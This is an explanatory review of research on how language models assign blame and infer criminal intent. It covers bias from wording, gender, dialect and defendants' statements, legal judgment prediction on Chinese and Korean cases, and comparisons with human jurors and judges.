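Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the request matters more than any edit to the story, but their evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. They chose the 100 posts so that the four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore contained a higher proportion of close cases, and any change would have flipped a larger share of its verdicts.

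Four models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%. In the three whose reasoning the researchers could read, signs that the model was rechecking its conclusion tended to appear on the same posts. When a post had these signs in every format, verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it had none. The models seem to recheck because a case is close, and rechecking seems to do little to make their verdicts consistent.

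### Statements from defendants

A defendant's statement is harder to classify than a change of wording, because it can contain new facts as well as emotion. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) uses 500 disputed criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. In one, a woman killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight. She tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle, and that she is deeply sorry but never planned to kill him.

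Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. The jurors either acquitted the defendant or chose a charge from a list. Wu compared the severity of their verdicts with and without the statement, on a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, but it made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. The shifts were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

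Whether a verdict should have changed depends on what the defendant said. The bottle is legally relevant because it could support a claim of self-defence. Her regret may matter at sentencing, but it is poor evidence of what she intended during the fight, since people also regret accidents. Wu gives examples of models responding to both kinds of statement. In a case about a concealed murder weapon, a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash switched from guilty to not guilty after the defendant explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. A juror played by GPT-4o Mini switched from not guilty to guilty, noting a defendant's regret but adding that his "position of privilege" made him less sympathetic. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's jurors convicted because the defendant's statement was inconsistent, which is a legitimate reason to doubt it.

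The average shift combines all of these reactions and does not show how findings of intent changed. The available charges often required different mental states, so moving from murder to manslaughter could reflect a new conclusion about the defendant's mind. But the severity score does not distinguish this from a change caused by self-defence or by doubts about the evidence.

Wu used the lawyer's ratings of each statement to separate the effects of emotion and remorse. Emotional statements made a modest majority of models more lenient. Remorse made some models, including DeepSeek V4, more lenient and others, including Grok 4.3, harsher, but it had no clear effect on about half. Results were more consistent when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Most models were then more lenient, and none was significantly harsher.

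That last influence is legally irrelevant, but the prompt partly encouraged it by stating that the role's background "may affect your decision". A model that favoured defendants like its juror may therefore have been following instructions. The result is a warning to lawyers who use simulated juries to prepare for trial, but it is weaker evidence of how a model without a persona would judge a defendant. A cleaner test of emotion would also keep every factual claim in the statement the same and change only its tone.

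Wu ran a small check with 12 Americans without legal training, who gave verdicts on 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. Their verdicts also became slightly harsher, by 0.29 points on average; 70% did not change, 17% became harsher and 13% became more lenient. Participants were more lenient when the statement was more emotional and harsher when it was more remorseful. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models became harsher.

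This supports the idea that a statement can backfire with people as well as with models. But the models' average shifts ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher, and 12 people are too few to show which model behaves most like a real jury. The participants may also have stuck to their first verdict because they had just given it.

### Passive voice and anger

A passive sentence can leave out the person who acted, as when "someone broke into a car" becomes "a car was broken into". Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, cite Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) as evidence that people hold someone less responsible when the sentence leaves that person out. Their own experiment looked for a similar sensitivity to wording in four models, but it did not measure blame. The models predicted which of three candidates an employer would prefer, and whether a man or woman who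 saw a car break-in would go to the police, ask a neighbour for help or leave.

Switching between active and passive voice had small effects. Models chose going to the police 76.8% of the time after an active sentence, 75.8% after a passive one that left out the thief, and 80.6% after a passive one that mentioned the thief. In the hiring task, they chose the favourite candidate, who had a Harvard MBA, 83.0% to 87.5% of the time, whatever the grammar. The effect was larger for GPT-3.5, an older model, whose predictions of going to the police fell by 13.2 points with the passive.

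Grammatical voice doesn't matter legally as long as the reader can tell who did what. But if a report mentions only that "the valve was left open", it may omit who left it open, which an investigator needs to know. A model that blames a worker less after reading this sentence could be responding to the missing evidence rather than the passive voice. A fair test of whether voice affects blame would identify the worker elsewhere in the report and then compare "he left the valve open" with "the valve was left open".

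In earlier experiments, people who were angry about something unrelated to the case assigned more blame and punishment in legal vignettes, although the effect weakened when they knew they would have to account for their decisions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. They induced emotions either by prompting the model to simulate a feeling or by adding a set of numbers representing the emotion to its internal activity while it worked.

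Tak and colleagues found that inducing anger in Qwen3-4B led it to recommend more severe punishment in vignettes about torts and crimes, as anger does in people. Unrelated anger has no legal relevance, so this change is an error. The practical danger is uncertain, though, because prompted emotions often had exaggerated effects in the other tasks. For example, the model refused every gamble after a prompt describing mild fear, which suggests that it was acting out what a frightened person is supposed to do. Few employers would ask a model to be angry, but many might paste in a furious complaint. The result doesn't show what effect that would have, because Tak and colleagues varied the emotion assigned to the model, not the tone of the case.

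### Gender in everyday conflicts

A fair judge should also usually ignore the identity of the people involved. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from the same Reddit forum to test whether gender affects how models assign blame. The title refers to people's well-known tendency to rate women more favourably than men on moral and social qualities.

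A model could favour women in two quite different ways. It could excuse a woman for conduct it would condemn in a man, or it could condemn conduct more readily when the person on the receiving end is a woman. Comparing posts by men with posts by women would mix these up, and men and women may also write about different conflicts. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to produce four versions of every post, changing only words that reveal gender:

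| | Other party is a man | Other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator is a man** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Narrator is a woman** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The versions in each column differ only in the narrator's gender, so comparing them shows whether a model is more lenient towards women as narrators. The versions in each row differ only in the gender of the person affected by the narrator's conduct. A model that is lenient with everyone would be equally lenient in all four versions, which matters here because the models cleared the narrator in 75% to 96% of cases. A model that is lenient only towards the women it judges would respond to the narrator's gender but not to the other party's.

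In one post, the narrator refuses to move closer to a partner's university because of the rent and the partner's student debt. All four models cleared the narrator when both partners were men, but three of them blamed him when the partner was changed to a woman. GPT-5 mini now objected that he was putting pressure on her career decisions.

The researchers estimated both effects with a regression that gives each post its own baseline, so that posts describing worse behaviour don't distort the comparison. In the table, a number above 1 means the model was more likely to blame the narrator.

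| Model | Change in odds of blame if narrator is a woman | Change in odds of blame if other party is a woman | Verdicts that changed | Net change in women's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 19.1% | 5.2% |

Every model showed both kinds of favouritism, but the other party's gender mattered much more than the narrator's, even though the models were judging the narrator.

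Few verdicts changed despite the large multipliers, because the multipliers apply to the odds of being blamed and most of these narrators were very unlikely to be blamed. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blame to 90%, but raises a 1% chance only to 8.5%. The researchers had also kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's readers agreed, which removed many of the close cases where gender could have changed the verdict.

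Some of the changed verdicts were also random. Random changes should favour men about as often as women, so they should cancel out in the last column, which subtracts the changes favouring men from those favouring women. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men, a difference of 4.8% of all comparisons. This is the best single estimate of how often gender decided a case, and it is still large for a system that might handle thousands of complaints.

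Changing one partner's gender can turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic relationships. A female other party still increased the odds of blame in all four models, but only by a factor of about 2.1 to 4.2. Romantic conflicts therefore account for much of the largest effects, but not the whole pattern. The leniency towards female narrators remained statistically significant in three models and narrowly missed significance in Qwen-32B.

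The researchers also asked the models to rate the other party. The models rated a woman as more reasonable, more harmed, more deserving of sympathy and less responsible for the conflict than a man in the same position. The differences were around half a point or less on a ten-point scale. Increases in perceived harm, sympathy and reasonableness were most consistently linked to a switch to blaming the narrator. This fits a protective attitude towards women, but the same bias may have produced both the ratings and the verdicts, without the ratings causing the verdicts.

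Gender was almost always legally irrelevant in these disputes, so a model should have given all four versions the same verdict, but the experiment doesn't show which verdict was right. The forum's readers had blamed the narrator in 44.3% of the posts where Llama 3.1 70B started blaming the narrator once the other party became a woman, compared with 17.4% of the posts where its verdict stayed the same. In many of the cases where the verdict changed, the model's mistake may therefore have been to excuse the narrator's behaviour towards a man, rather than to blame the same behaviour towards a woman.

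### Victims, prestige and dialect

People tend to rate someone as more moral after learning that another person has harmed them, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. They also let prestige in one respect influence unrelated judgments, which is a halo effect. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for both effects: two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results are normally averages of ten runs, and the human figures come from earlier research. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no usable answers in the last two tests.

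| What changed | Effect in people | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate broke the woman's iPad | Her character rating rose 0.5 points out of 9 | Rose 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The employer accused of discrimination was prestigious | Damages were 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| The embezzler was a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence was 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
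| The expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rose 1.5 points out of 10 | Rose 0.1 to 0.6 points |

The error is clearest in the iPad story, because having her iPad broken does not make the victim more honest. Her character is also normally irrelevant to whether the classmate broke it on purpose. But Liu asked only about the victim, so a model that rated her higher would not necessarily judge the classmate more harshly.

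The prestige tests are less clear. A well-known company may be richer and pay higher salaries, which could justify larger damages for lost earnings or a larger punishment. A doctor who steals from patients abuses a position of trust, which a court may consider in sentencing. Some of the difference could therefore come from reasonable inferences about details the story leaves out. To isolate prestige, the vignettes would have to state the employees' pay, the company's wealth and the access that the embezzler's job provided. An expert's university is a weak guide to the quality of the testimony, and it influenced the models less than it influenced people.

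The averages are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so one extreme answer in ten could change its result considerably. Liu's finding that models do not penalise a sexual assault victim for having consented earlier in the evening has even weaker support. People rated such a victim 0.9 points lower than one who had never consented. Only the two versions of ChatGPT rated both victims, and both gave each victim 9 out of 9. Because 9 was the highest possible rating, the scale could have hidden a more favourable view of either victim.

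In these experiments, the prompt states the gender or occupation, but people also reveal who they are by how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models up to GPT-4 responded to African American English and standardised American English, using prompts that never mentioned race. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

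The researchers used texts like these as the only evidence in hypothetical trials and compared the probabilities each model assigned to conviction and acquittal. The models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and in 62.1% when the defendant used the standard dialect. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models preferred a death sentence to a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with the standard dialect.

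A dialect is not evidence of a crime, so none of this difference was justified. The high conviction rates for both groups were also unjustified, since the texts were ordinary tweets and proved nothing. The figures combine paired texts with the same meaning and unpaired texts about different subjects, so subject matter could explain some of the gap, although the two sets gave similar results overall. We can also infer little from these artificial trials about how much dialect would matter in a case with real evidence.

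When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive adjectives, including "brilliant" and "passionate", but they were all negative when dialect was the only clue to race. Training on human feedback had made GPT-3.5's answers to direct questions much more favourable than those of its predecessor, GPT-3, but had no clear effect on the associations prompted by dialect. Larger models also showed more of this dialect-based prejudice than smaller ones.

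GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. The current size of the dialect gap is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini still reacts to irrelevant details about people, but they varied gender, not dialect. Wu tested much newer models on criminal cases but changed the defendants' backgrounds and statements together, so the results don't isolate the effect of dialect. Anyone checking a current model would need to give it the same statement in both dialects, because a test that only names the defendant's race could miss the prejudice, as it would have with GPT-4.

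## Can models find the mental element in real criminal cases?

Unlike most vignettes, real case files rarely state what the defendant knew or wanted, so a model has to infer it. Most tests of whether models can do this come from research on legal judgment prediction. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) defines this task as predicting the applicable articles of law, the charge and the length of the sentence from a description of the facts. The test cases often come from CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases.

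### Same act, different charge

Suppose a man shoves someone during an argument, and the victim falls, hits his head and dies. Under Chinese law, the charge is intentional homicide if the defendant meant to kill, intentional injury causing death if he meant only to hurt, and negligent homicide if he meant neither but should have foreseen the death. The shove and the death are the same for all three charges, so a model can't tell them apart by the act alone, as it can with theft and arson.

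Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to name the most likely charge without comparing it with similar ones. Their system, GLARE, makes a model list similar charges, read earlier cases with an explanation of why the other charges did not fit, and search for missing legal rules. On 1,000 CAIL2018 cases, QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, chose the right charge 82.5% of the time by itself, 89.4% when it also saw five similar earlier cases, and 89.7% with the full system. Most of the gain came from seeing similar cases. The test covered 190 charges, many of which differ in the act, so these figures are weak evidence of how well models identify intent.

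Earlier cases can also mislead a model, because search programs usually look for similar text. A fatal shove resembles other fatal shoves, whatever each person intended. If every case the program finds is a conviction for intentional injury, the model may never consider negligent homicide. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a procedure that could reduce this risk. The model drafts a charge, a program retrieves some earlier cases with that charge and some with other charges, and the model then decides. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 55.3 to 60.2 out of 100 on a test with 215 possible charges. Training the model to imitate its own assisted answers raised the score to 69.5, even without the search.

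*LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Liang, Ma and Zhu, 2026) focuses on charges that are easy to confuse, including intentional injury and intentional homicide. A language model picks out the legally relevant words in case descriptions and judges which factors cause which. ALBERT, a much smaller model, then learns from labelled cases to choose the charge, giving more weight to the words with the strongest estimated causal effect. This system chose the correct charge in 90.3% of the personal injury cases and 89.3% on average across five groups of similar charges. Qwen3-14B, which had no training on these cases, averaged 68.0%.

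The comparison shows the value of training on labelled cases more than that of causal reasoning, since BERT, an ordinary text classifier from 2018, reached 88.5% with similar training. The 90.3% score also does not establish that the system can usually recognise an intention to kill, because many victims of intentional injury survive and a classifier could do well by checking whether anybody died. A stricter test would use only cases in which the victim died.

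### What a case file contains

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) points out that real jurors have to infer a defendant's state of mind mostly from the act and its circumstances. Witnesses do not testify that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk. In a homicide case, the circumstances might include the choice of weapon, the number of blows, earlier threats and whether the defendant called for help.

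Models that predict judgments usually get these clues from a statement of facts written by a prosecutor or judge who has already reached a conclusion. The statement may leave out facts that point to a different conclusion. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that such accounts favour the prosecution even when the court acquits.

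Sometimes the case text contains the conclusion. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors and had to remove statements that the evidence was lawful and sufficient, because these ruled out one of the possible answers. Their legal experts also added material to some statements of facts that were too brief to support the prosecutor's decision. These additions make the cases more complete but also fit the facts more closely to the answer the model has to predict.

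### Cases that never reach trial

According to Lu and colleagues, the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions has been below 0.1% since 2010, so a program that always predicted "guilty" would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. This is why most research on judgment prediction tests only whether models can identify which crime the defendant committed. A model can therefore score well without having to recognise an innocent person.

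Lu and colleagues looked instead at the stage before trial, where prosecutors decide whether to bring a case at all. A model has to choose between prosecuting, dropping the case for lack of evidence, dropping it because the suspect is not guilty in law, and dropping it because a guilty suspect does not need punishment. The researchers score each answer with F1, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

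For a given answer, $P$ is the share of cases where the model gives that answer and is right, out of all the cases where it gives that answer. $R$ is the share of cases where that answer is right in which the model gives it. A perfect score is 1. The first column of the table shows the average F1 across all charges in CAIL2018, and the other columns show the F1 for each prosecutorial decision.

| Model | Choosing the charge | Prosecute | Lack of evidence | Not guilty in law | Guilty, no punishment |
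|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

All five models did much worse at recognising that a suspect was not guilty in law than at choosing a charge. This does not prove that they lean towards guilt, because when not-guilty cases are rare, a model can also get a low F1 score by clearing too many suspects. Suppose 4,000 suspects should be prosecuted and 100 are not guilty, and a model gets 90% of each group right. It clears 90 innocent suspects but also 400 guilty ones, so its F1 for "not guilty" is only about 0.30, the same as GPT-5.4's.

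More reasoning helped with some decisions but not others. In a further test, GPT-5.4's score for "not guilty in law" rose from 0.54 without reasoning to 0.78 with a medium amount, while its score for "guilty, no punishment" fell from 0.45 to 0.38. Lack of intent is only one reason a suspect may be not guilty in law, so the test doesn't show how well the models judge the mental element itself.

### Adding a defence lawyer

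Jeong and Lee measure a lean towards guilt directly, with the false guilty rate:

$$\text{False guilty rate} = \frac{\text{innocent defendants found guilty}}{\text{all innocent defendants}}$$

They also report the reverse error, the share of guilty defendants that the model acquits. A defendant counts as "innocent" if the court acquitted them or, in some test cases, if a language model rewrote a real conviction to make the defendant innocent.

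Their system, OBJECTION, follows the order in which courts in Germany, South Korea and many other civil law countries analyse a crime:

1. *Offence*: does the conduct meet the definition of the crime, including its mental element?
2. *Unlawfulness*: was there a justification, such as self-defence?
3. *Culpability*: can the defendant be held personally responsible, or was he, for example, insane? (This is narrower than culpability in the *Model Penal Code*.)

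At each stage, a model acting as the judge gives a first answer. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as a defence lawyer and looks for reasonable doubt, quoting the facts in support. The judge reads the objections and decides again, accepting only points that fit the facts. If the answer favours the defendant, the system acquits and skips the remaining stages.

Before the first stage, the model sorts the facts under four headings: the offender, the victim or target, the physical act and its consequences, and the offender's state of mind. Jeong and Lee intend this to stop the model from treating a death as proof of intent to kill.

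They tested each part by removing it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on two sets of Chinese cases, CAIL and ELAM. The innocent defendants in both sets were created by rewriting cases that ended in conviction. "Correct" is the average of the share of innocent defendants acquitted and the share of guilty ones convicted.

| Version | CAIL: innocent found guilty | CAIL: guilty acquitted | CAIL: correct | ELAM: innocent found guilty | ELAM: guilty acquitted | ELAM: correct |
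|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.7% | 33.9% | 77.7% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 77.6% |
| No lawyer | 27.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 38.8% | 2.0% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary critic instead of lawyer | 55.7% | 5.7% | 69.3% | 56.4% | 2.0% | 70.8% |
| No sorting of facts | 13.2% | 42.1% | 72.3% | 8.0% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| No separate stages | 31.1% | 72.1% | 48.4% | 34.8% | 68.0% | 48.6% |

Adding the lawyer reduced wrongful convictions on both datasets. It also reduced wrongful acquittals on CAIL, but on ELAM it increased them tenfold and slightly lowered overall accuracy. A critic that only checked the judge's reasoning did not reduce wrongful convictions, so the reduction came from the instruction to argue for the defence rather than from having a second opinion.

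Without the step that sorts the facts, the system acquitted more guilty defendants in both sets and convicted fewer innocent ones on ELAM. The separate heading for state of mind therefore seems to have limited the lawyer's objections more than it served its purpose of stopping the model from inferring intent from the harm.

### Real acquittals

When cases are rewritten to make the defendant innocent, the innocence can be too obvious. In one, a man chokes his wife until she stops moving, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building, then locks the door and leaves. A model could learn to predict acquittal whenever a story contains an odd excuse like this. Jeong and Lee therefore collected 3,412 South Korean judgments, including 2,121 acquittals. A rival system trained on rewritten Chinese cases wrongly predicted guilt for 9.3% of innocent defendants on CAIL, a Chinese dataset, but for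 82.9% of those in the Korean cases. Besides the rewriting, the change of country and legal system could explain some of that failure.

The next table compares OBJECTION with a simpler version that sorts the facts and uses the three stages but has no lawyer.

| Model | Innocent found guilty, no lawyer | Innocent found guilty, with lawyer | Guilty acquitted, no lawyer | Guilty acquitted, with lawyer |
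|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.7% | 58.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | 62.0% | n/a | n/a |

The paper's headline result, a fall in the false guilty rate from 82.9% to 16.7%, compares the rival system with OBJECTION running on Qwen. Other models gained less from the lawyer, which barely helped GPT-4.1 mini and raised Llama's false guilty rate. Even with the lawyer, both commercial models, neither of which is a leading model of late 2026, returned guilty verdicts for more than half of the defendants whom Korean courts had acquitted.

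Much of Qwen's improvement comes from acquitting more often. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the threshold for a guilty verdict but doesn't make Qwen better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. When they made the lawyer gentler, Qwen's false guilty rate rose from 16.7% to 58.8%. A rival method in which several copies of Qwen debate the case convicted 43.0% of innocent defendants but acquitted only 5.3% of guilty ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the lawyer and debate methods have almost the same accuracy, about 76%.

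Jeong and Lee prefer wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, in line with criminal law. The number of wrongful acquittals depends on how many defendants are innocent. If 5 in every 100 were innocent, a system with Qwen's error rates would acquit about four of them, along with about 30 of the 95 guilty defendants. That could be acceptable for a tool that flags cases for a lawyer to reread, but not for one that decides them.

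It is also unclear how often the model acquits for the right reason. The most common ground for acquittal was that the conduct did not meet the definition of the offence, often because the prosecution had failed to prove its account. A model given only that account may be unable to tell what was unproven. OBJECTION with Qwen scored 0.47 for identifying the right stage on the Korean cases, compared with 0.82 on CAIL. It also acquitted 370 guilty defendants at the first stage, even though in about 68% of these cases it had written that the defendant committed the offence. If the same error produced some of its correct acquittals, those acquittals are not evidence of legal understanding.

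Few of the cases isolate intent from other issues. A search for the phrase "no intent" found only 87 of the acquittals, although others may depend on intent, such as acquittals on fraud charges over what turned out to be ordinary unpaid debts.

### The man who held down his attacker

Jeong and Lee illustrate the method with a Korean case from 2019. After losing money at cards, a 76-year-old man came back to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and made shallow cuts to his abdomen and elbow. After someone took the knife away, the defendant knocked the man down and knelt on his neck while calling the police. Six minutes later, the defendant called again to ask why they had not come. The man kept struggling and making threats, so the defendant stayed on his neck for about ten minutes in all, until officers arrived. The man died of asphyxiation in hospital.

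The system classed the ten minutes of pressure and the death as part of the physical act, and the two calls as evidence of the defendant's state of mind. The calls are good evidence that he was not trying to kill, since few people would call the police while trying to kill someone. But they do not show whether he realised that kneeling on an old man's neck could be fatal, or whether he should have. Under the *Model Penal Code*, they count against purpose but do not settle whether he was reckless or negligent.

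The verdict changed at the second stage, over self-defence. The judge first found that the danger had ended when the knife was gone, and that ten minutes of pressure on an elderly man's neck was excessive. The lawyer objected that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, that the defendant had held him until the police arrived, and that such a danger is easy to underestimate in hindsight. The judge then accepted that the defendant had acted in justifiable self-defence.

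These are serious arguments, and a human lawyer would probably make them too. But the lawyer also claimed that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the man. "Someone" had just taken the knife, which suggests that another person was in the room and might have helped to hold his arms or legs. The judge accepted that there was no reasonable alternative, though it had been told to adopt only points that fit the facts. Police investigators who rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases gave them 4.86 out of 5 for sticking to the facts, so this kind of overstatement may be uncommon.

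### How well do people sort mental states?

People also find the mental element hard to identify, even when the text states it almost outright. Shen and colleagues wrote 30 stories about a man called John, each in five versions, one for each of the *Model Penal Code*'s four levels of culpability and one in which he is blameless. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there although he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will hit them.

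The 201 participants read one version of each story and chose the definition that fitted John's state of mind. Guessing would have been correct 20% of the time.

| Version of the story | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Nine criminal law professors who read all the versions averaged 84%, so the stories were reasonably clear to experts. Other participants, who chose punishments instead, usually gave similar punishments for knowing and reckless conduct, even with the definitions on the screen. Yet in Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless killing carried two to six years.

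Some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the definitions. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested different descriptions of the levels. People's ability to apply them was extremely sensitive to the language used, according to a summary by the University of Virginia School of Law.

Other studies have come closer to a real trial by making people infer the mental state. In Beattey and Fondacaro's *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* (2017), mock jurors often attributed purpose to defendants whom legal experts considered only negligent or reckless. *Modeling guilty minds* gave 212 people stories about smuggling and had them work out from behaviour whether someone knew he was carrying contraband. The participants distinguished the levels systematically and treated knowledge as a separate category, not as an extreme awareness of risk. But judging whether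 someone knew what was in a suitcase differs from judging whether he knew an act would kill, and the participants' answers could be consistent without being correct.

Jurors who understand the levels may still not use them as the law intends. *Decoding Guilty Minds*, a 2018 article, found that people could apply the code's framework with little or no training, but tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

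Nobody appears to have published the same sorting test on language models. Wu's simulated jurors come closest, but they chose charges rather than mental states, and named only the most severe crime when a defendant was guilty of several. Shen's test would be easy to run on a model, since the article prints all 150 versions. But a high score would mean little, because the stories have been public since 2011 and phrases such as "practically certain" reveal the answer. A version of the smuggling study with new stories would be more informative.

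### Past verdicts as the right answer

In judgment prediction, a model is scored as correct when it agrees with the court or prosecutor. This is reasonable for a lawyer who wants to know what a court will probably do, but it is a weaker test of whether the model has identified the defendant's state of mind, because the court may have been wrong. If judges tend to see purpose in careless conduct, as Beattey and Fondacaro's mock jurors did, a model with the same tendency will score higher. An acquittal for lack of evidence also shows only that nobody proved intent, and the defendant may still have had it.

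Training on more acquittals could correct the imbalance in the data, but rewarding right answers alone may not be enough. When Lu and colleagues increased the share of particular decisions in a model's training, the model either became generally more likely to give those decisions or learned too little about the difficult legal boundaries. To teach a model about intent, developers would probably need cases in which experts had marked the facts for and against a finding of intent.

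Results from China should also be applied cautiously in other countries, because Chinese charges do not correspond to American ones. Under Chinese law, a person acts intentionally if he foresees a harmful result and allows it to happen, which includes some conduct that would be reckless under the *Model Penal Code*. People in the two countries may apply categories of mental state differently too. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Justin Levinson in which students in Beijing and at two American universities read about crimes where the offender's state of mind was ambiguous. The Chinese students chose more culpable mental states on average and were more likely to convict for attempted murder.

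The three stages in OBJECTION would also need adapting for an American court, although a defence lawyer's objections would fit there. The charge of intentional injury causing death is harder to adapt because it combines an intention to hurt with a death that the defendant did not intend. A model can correctly predict this charge for the man who shoved his opponent without determining whether he was reckless or negligent about the death, which is the difference between manslaughter and negligent homicide under the *Model Penal Code*.

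## How do models compare with judges and jurors?

Researchers can give the same case to judges, jurors and models and compare their answers. This avoids scoring models against past verdicts, which may be wrong. The comparison shows where the answers differ, but people disagree about what standard to use to decide which are right.

### How courts use models now

A growing number of American lawyers and judges use AI for tasks such as legal research, summarizing cases, and preparing filings and arguments, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* Some private arbitrators also use models for legal analysis (Posner and Saran, *Judge AI*, 2026).

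Federal judges who want to try a leading model have few good options. Lawfare, a website about law and security, lists three: abstain, experiment through a personal account on consumer terms, or rely on the AI built into legal research services. Appeal courts have started to comment on judges' use of AI. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit discussed a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI to supplement work on a Texas election case. Jones repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). None of this shows how often judges ask a model about a defendant's state of mind.

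### Do professional judges ignore the outcome?

Professional judges seem an obvious group to compare models with, because they know the legal definitions and have applied them for years. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) tested whether outcomes affect such judges' findings of intent. They chose France, where professionals decide nearly all criminal trials. Thirty-six judges read both versions of Knobe's chairman story, and 86% said the chairman had acted intentionally in the harm version, compared with 11% in the help version. Although the judges saw the two versions together, 78% answered them differently.

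Another 32 judges read about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new road and says he doesn't care at all about the environment. In one version, construction temporarily disturbs some animals. In the other, the animals die. On average, the judges rated their agreement that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment at 3.33 out of 7 when the animals were disturbed and 5.18 when they died (*d* = 1.06). Their ratings of blame rose by about the same amount.

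This severity effect is harder to defend than the Knobe effect. Someone who thinks the Knobe effect reflects correct usage can argue that harming the environment breaks a norm and helping it does not. But the mayor breaks the same norm in both versions. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that if severity counts, whether I broke a vase intentionally depends partly on how much the vase was worth.

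The samples were small, however, and the judges answered an online questionnaire that did not ask them to decide as if in court. They may have used "intentionally" as any French speaker would, and may apply the legal definition more carefully at work.

*Not as Bad as Painted?* (Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues, 2020) offers a less troubling explanation. A reader who learns that everything went back to normal may think the mayor did no harm, and nobody can intentionally cause a harm that didn't happen. The researchers gave a German version of the story to 80 advanced law students, whose average rating was 4.20 when the animals were disturbed and 4.95 when they died. After the researchers excluded five students who said there had been no harm, the gap shrank from 0.75 to 0.45 points and was no longer statistically significant.

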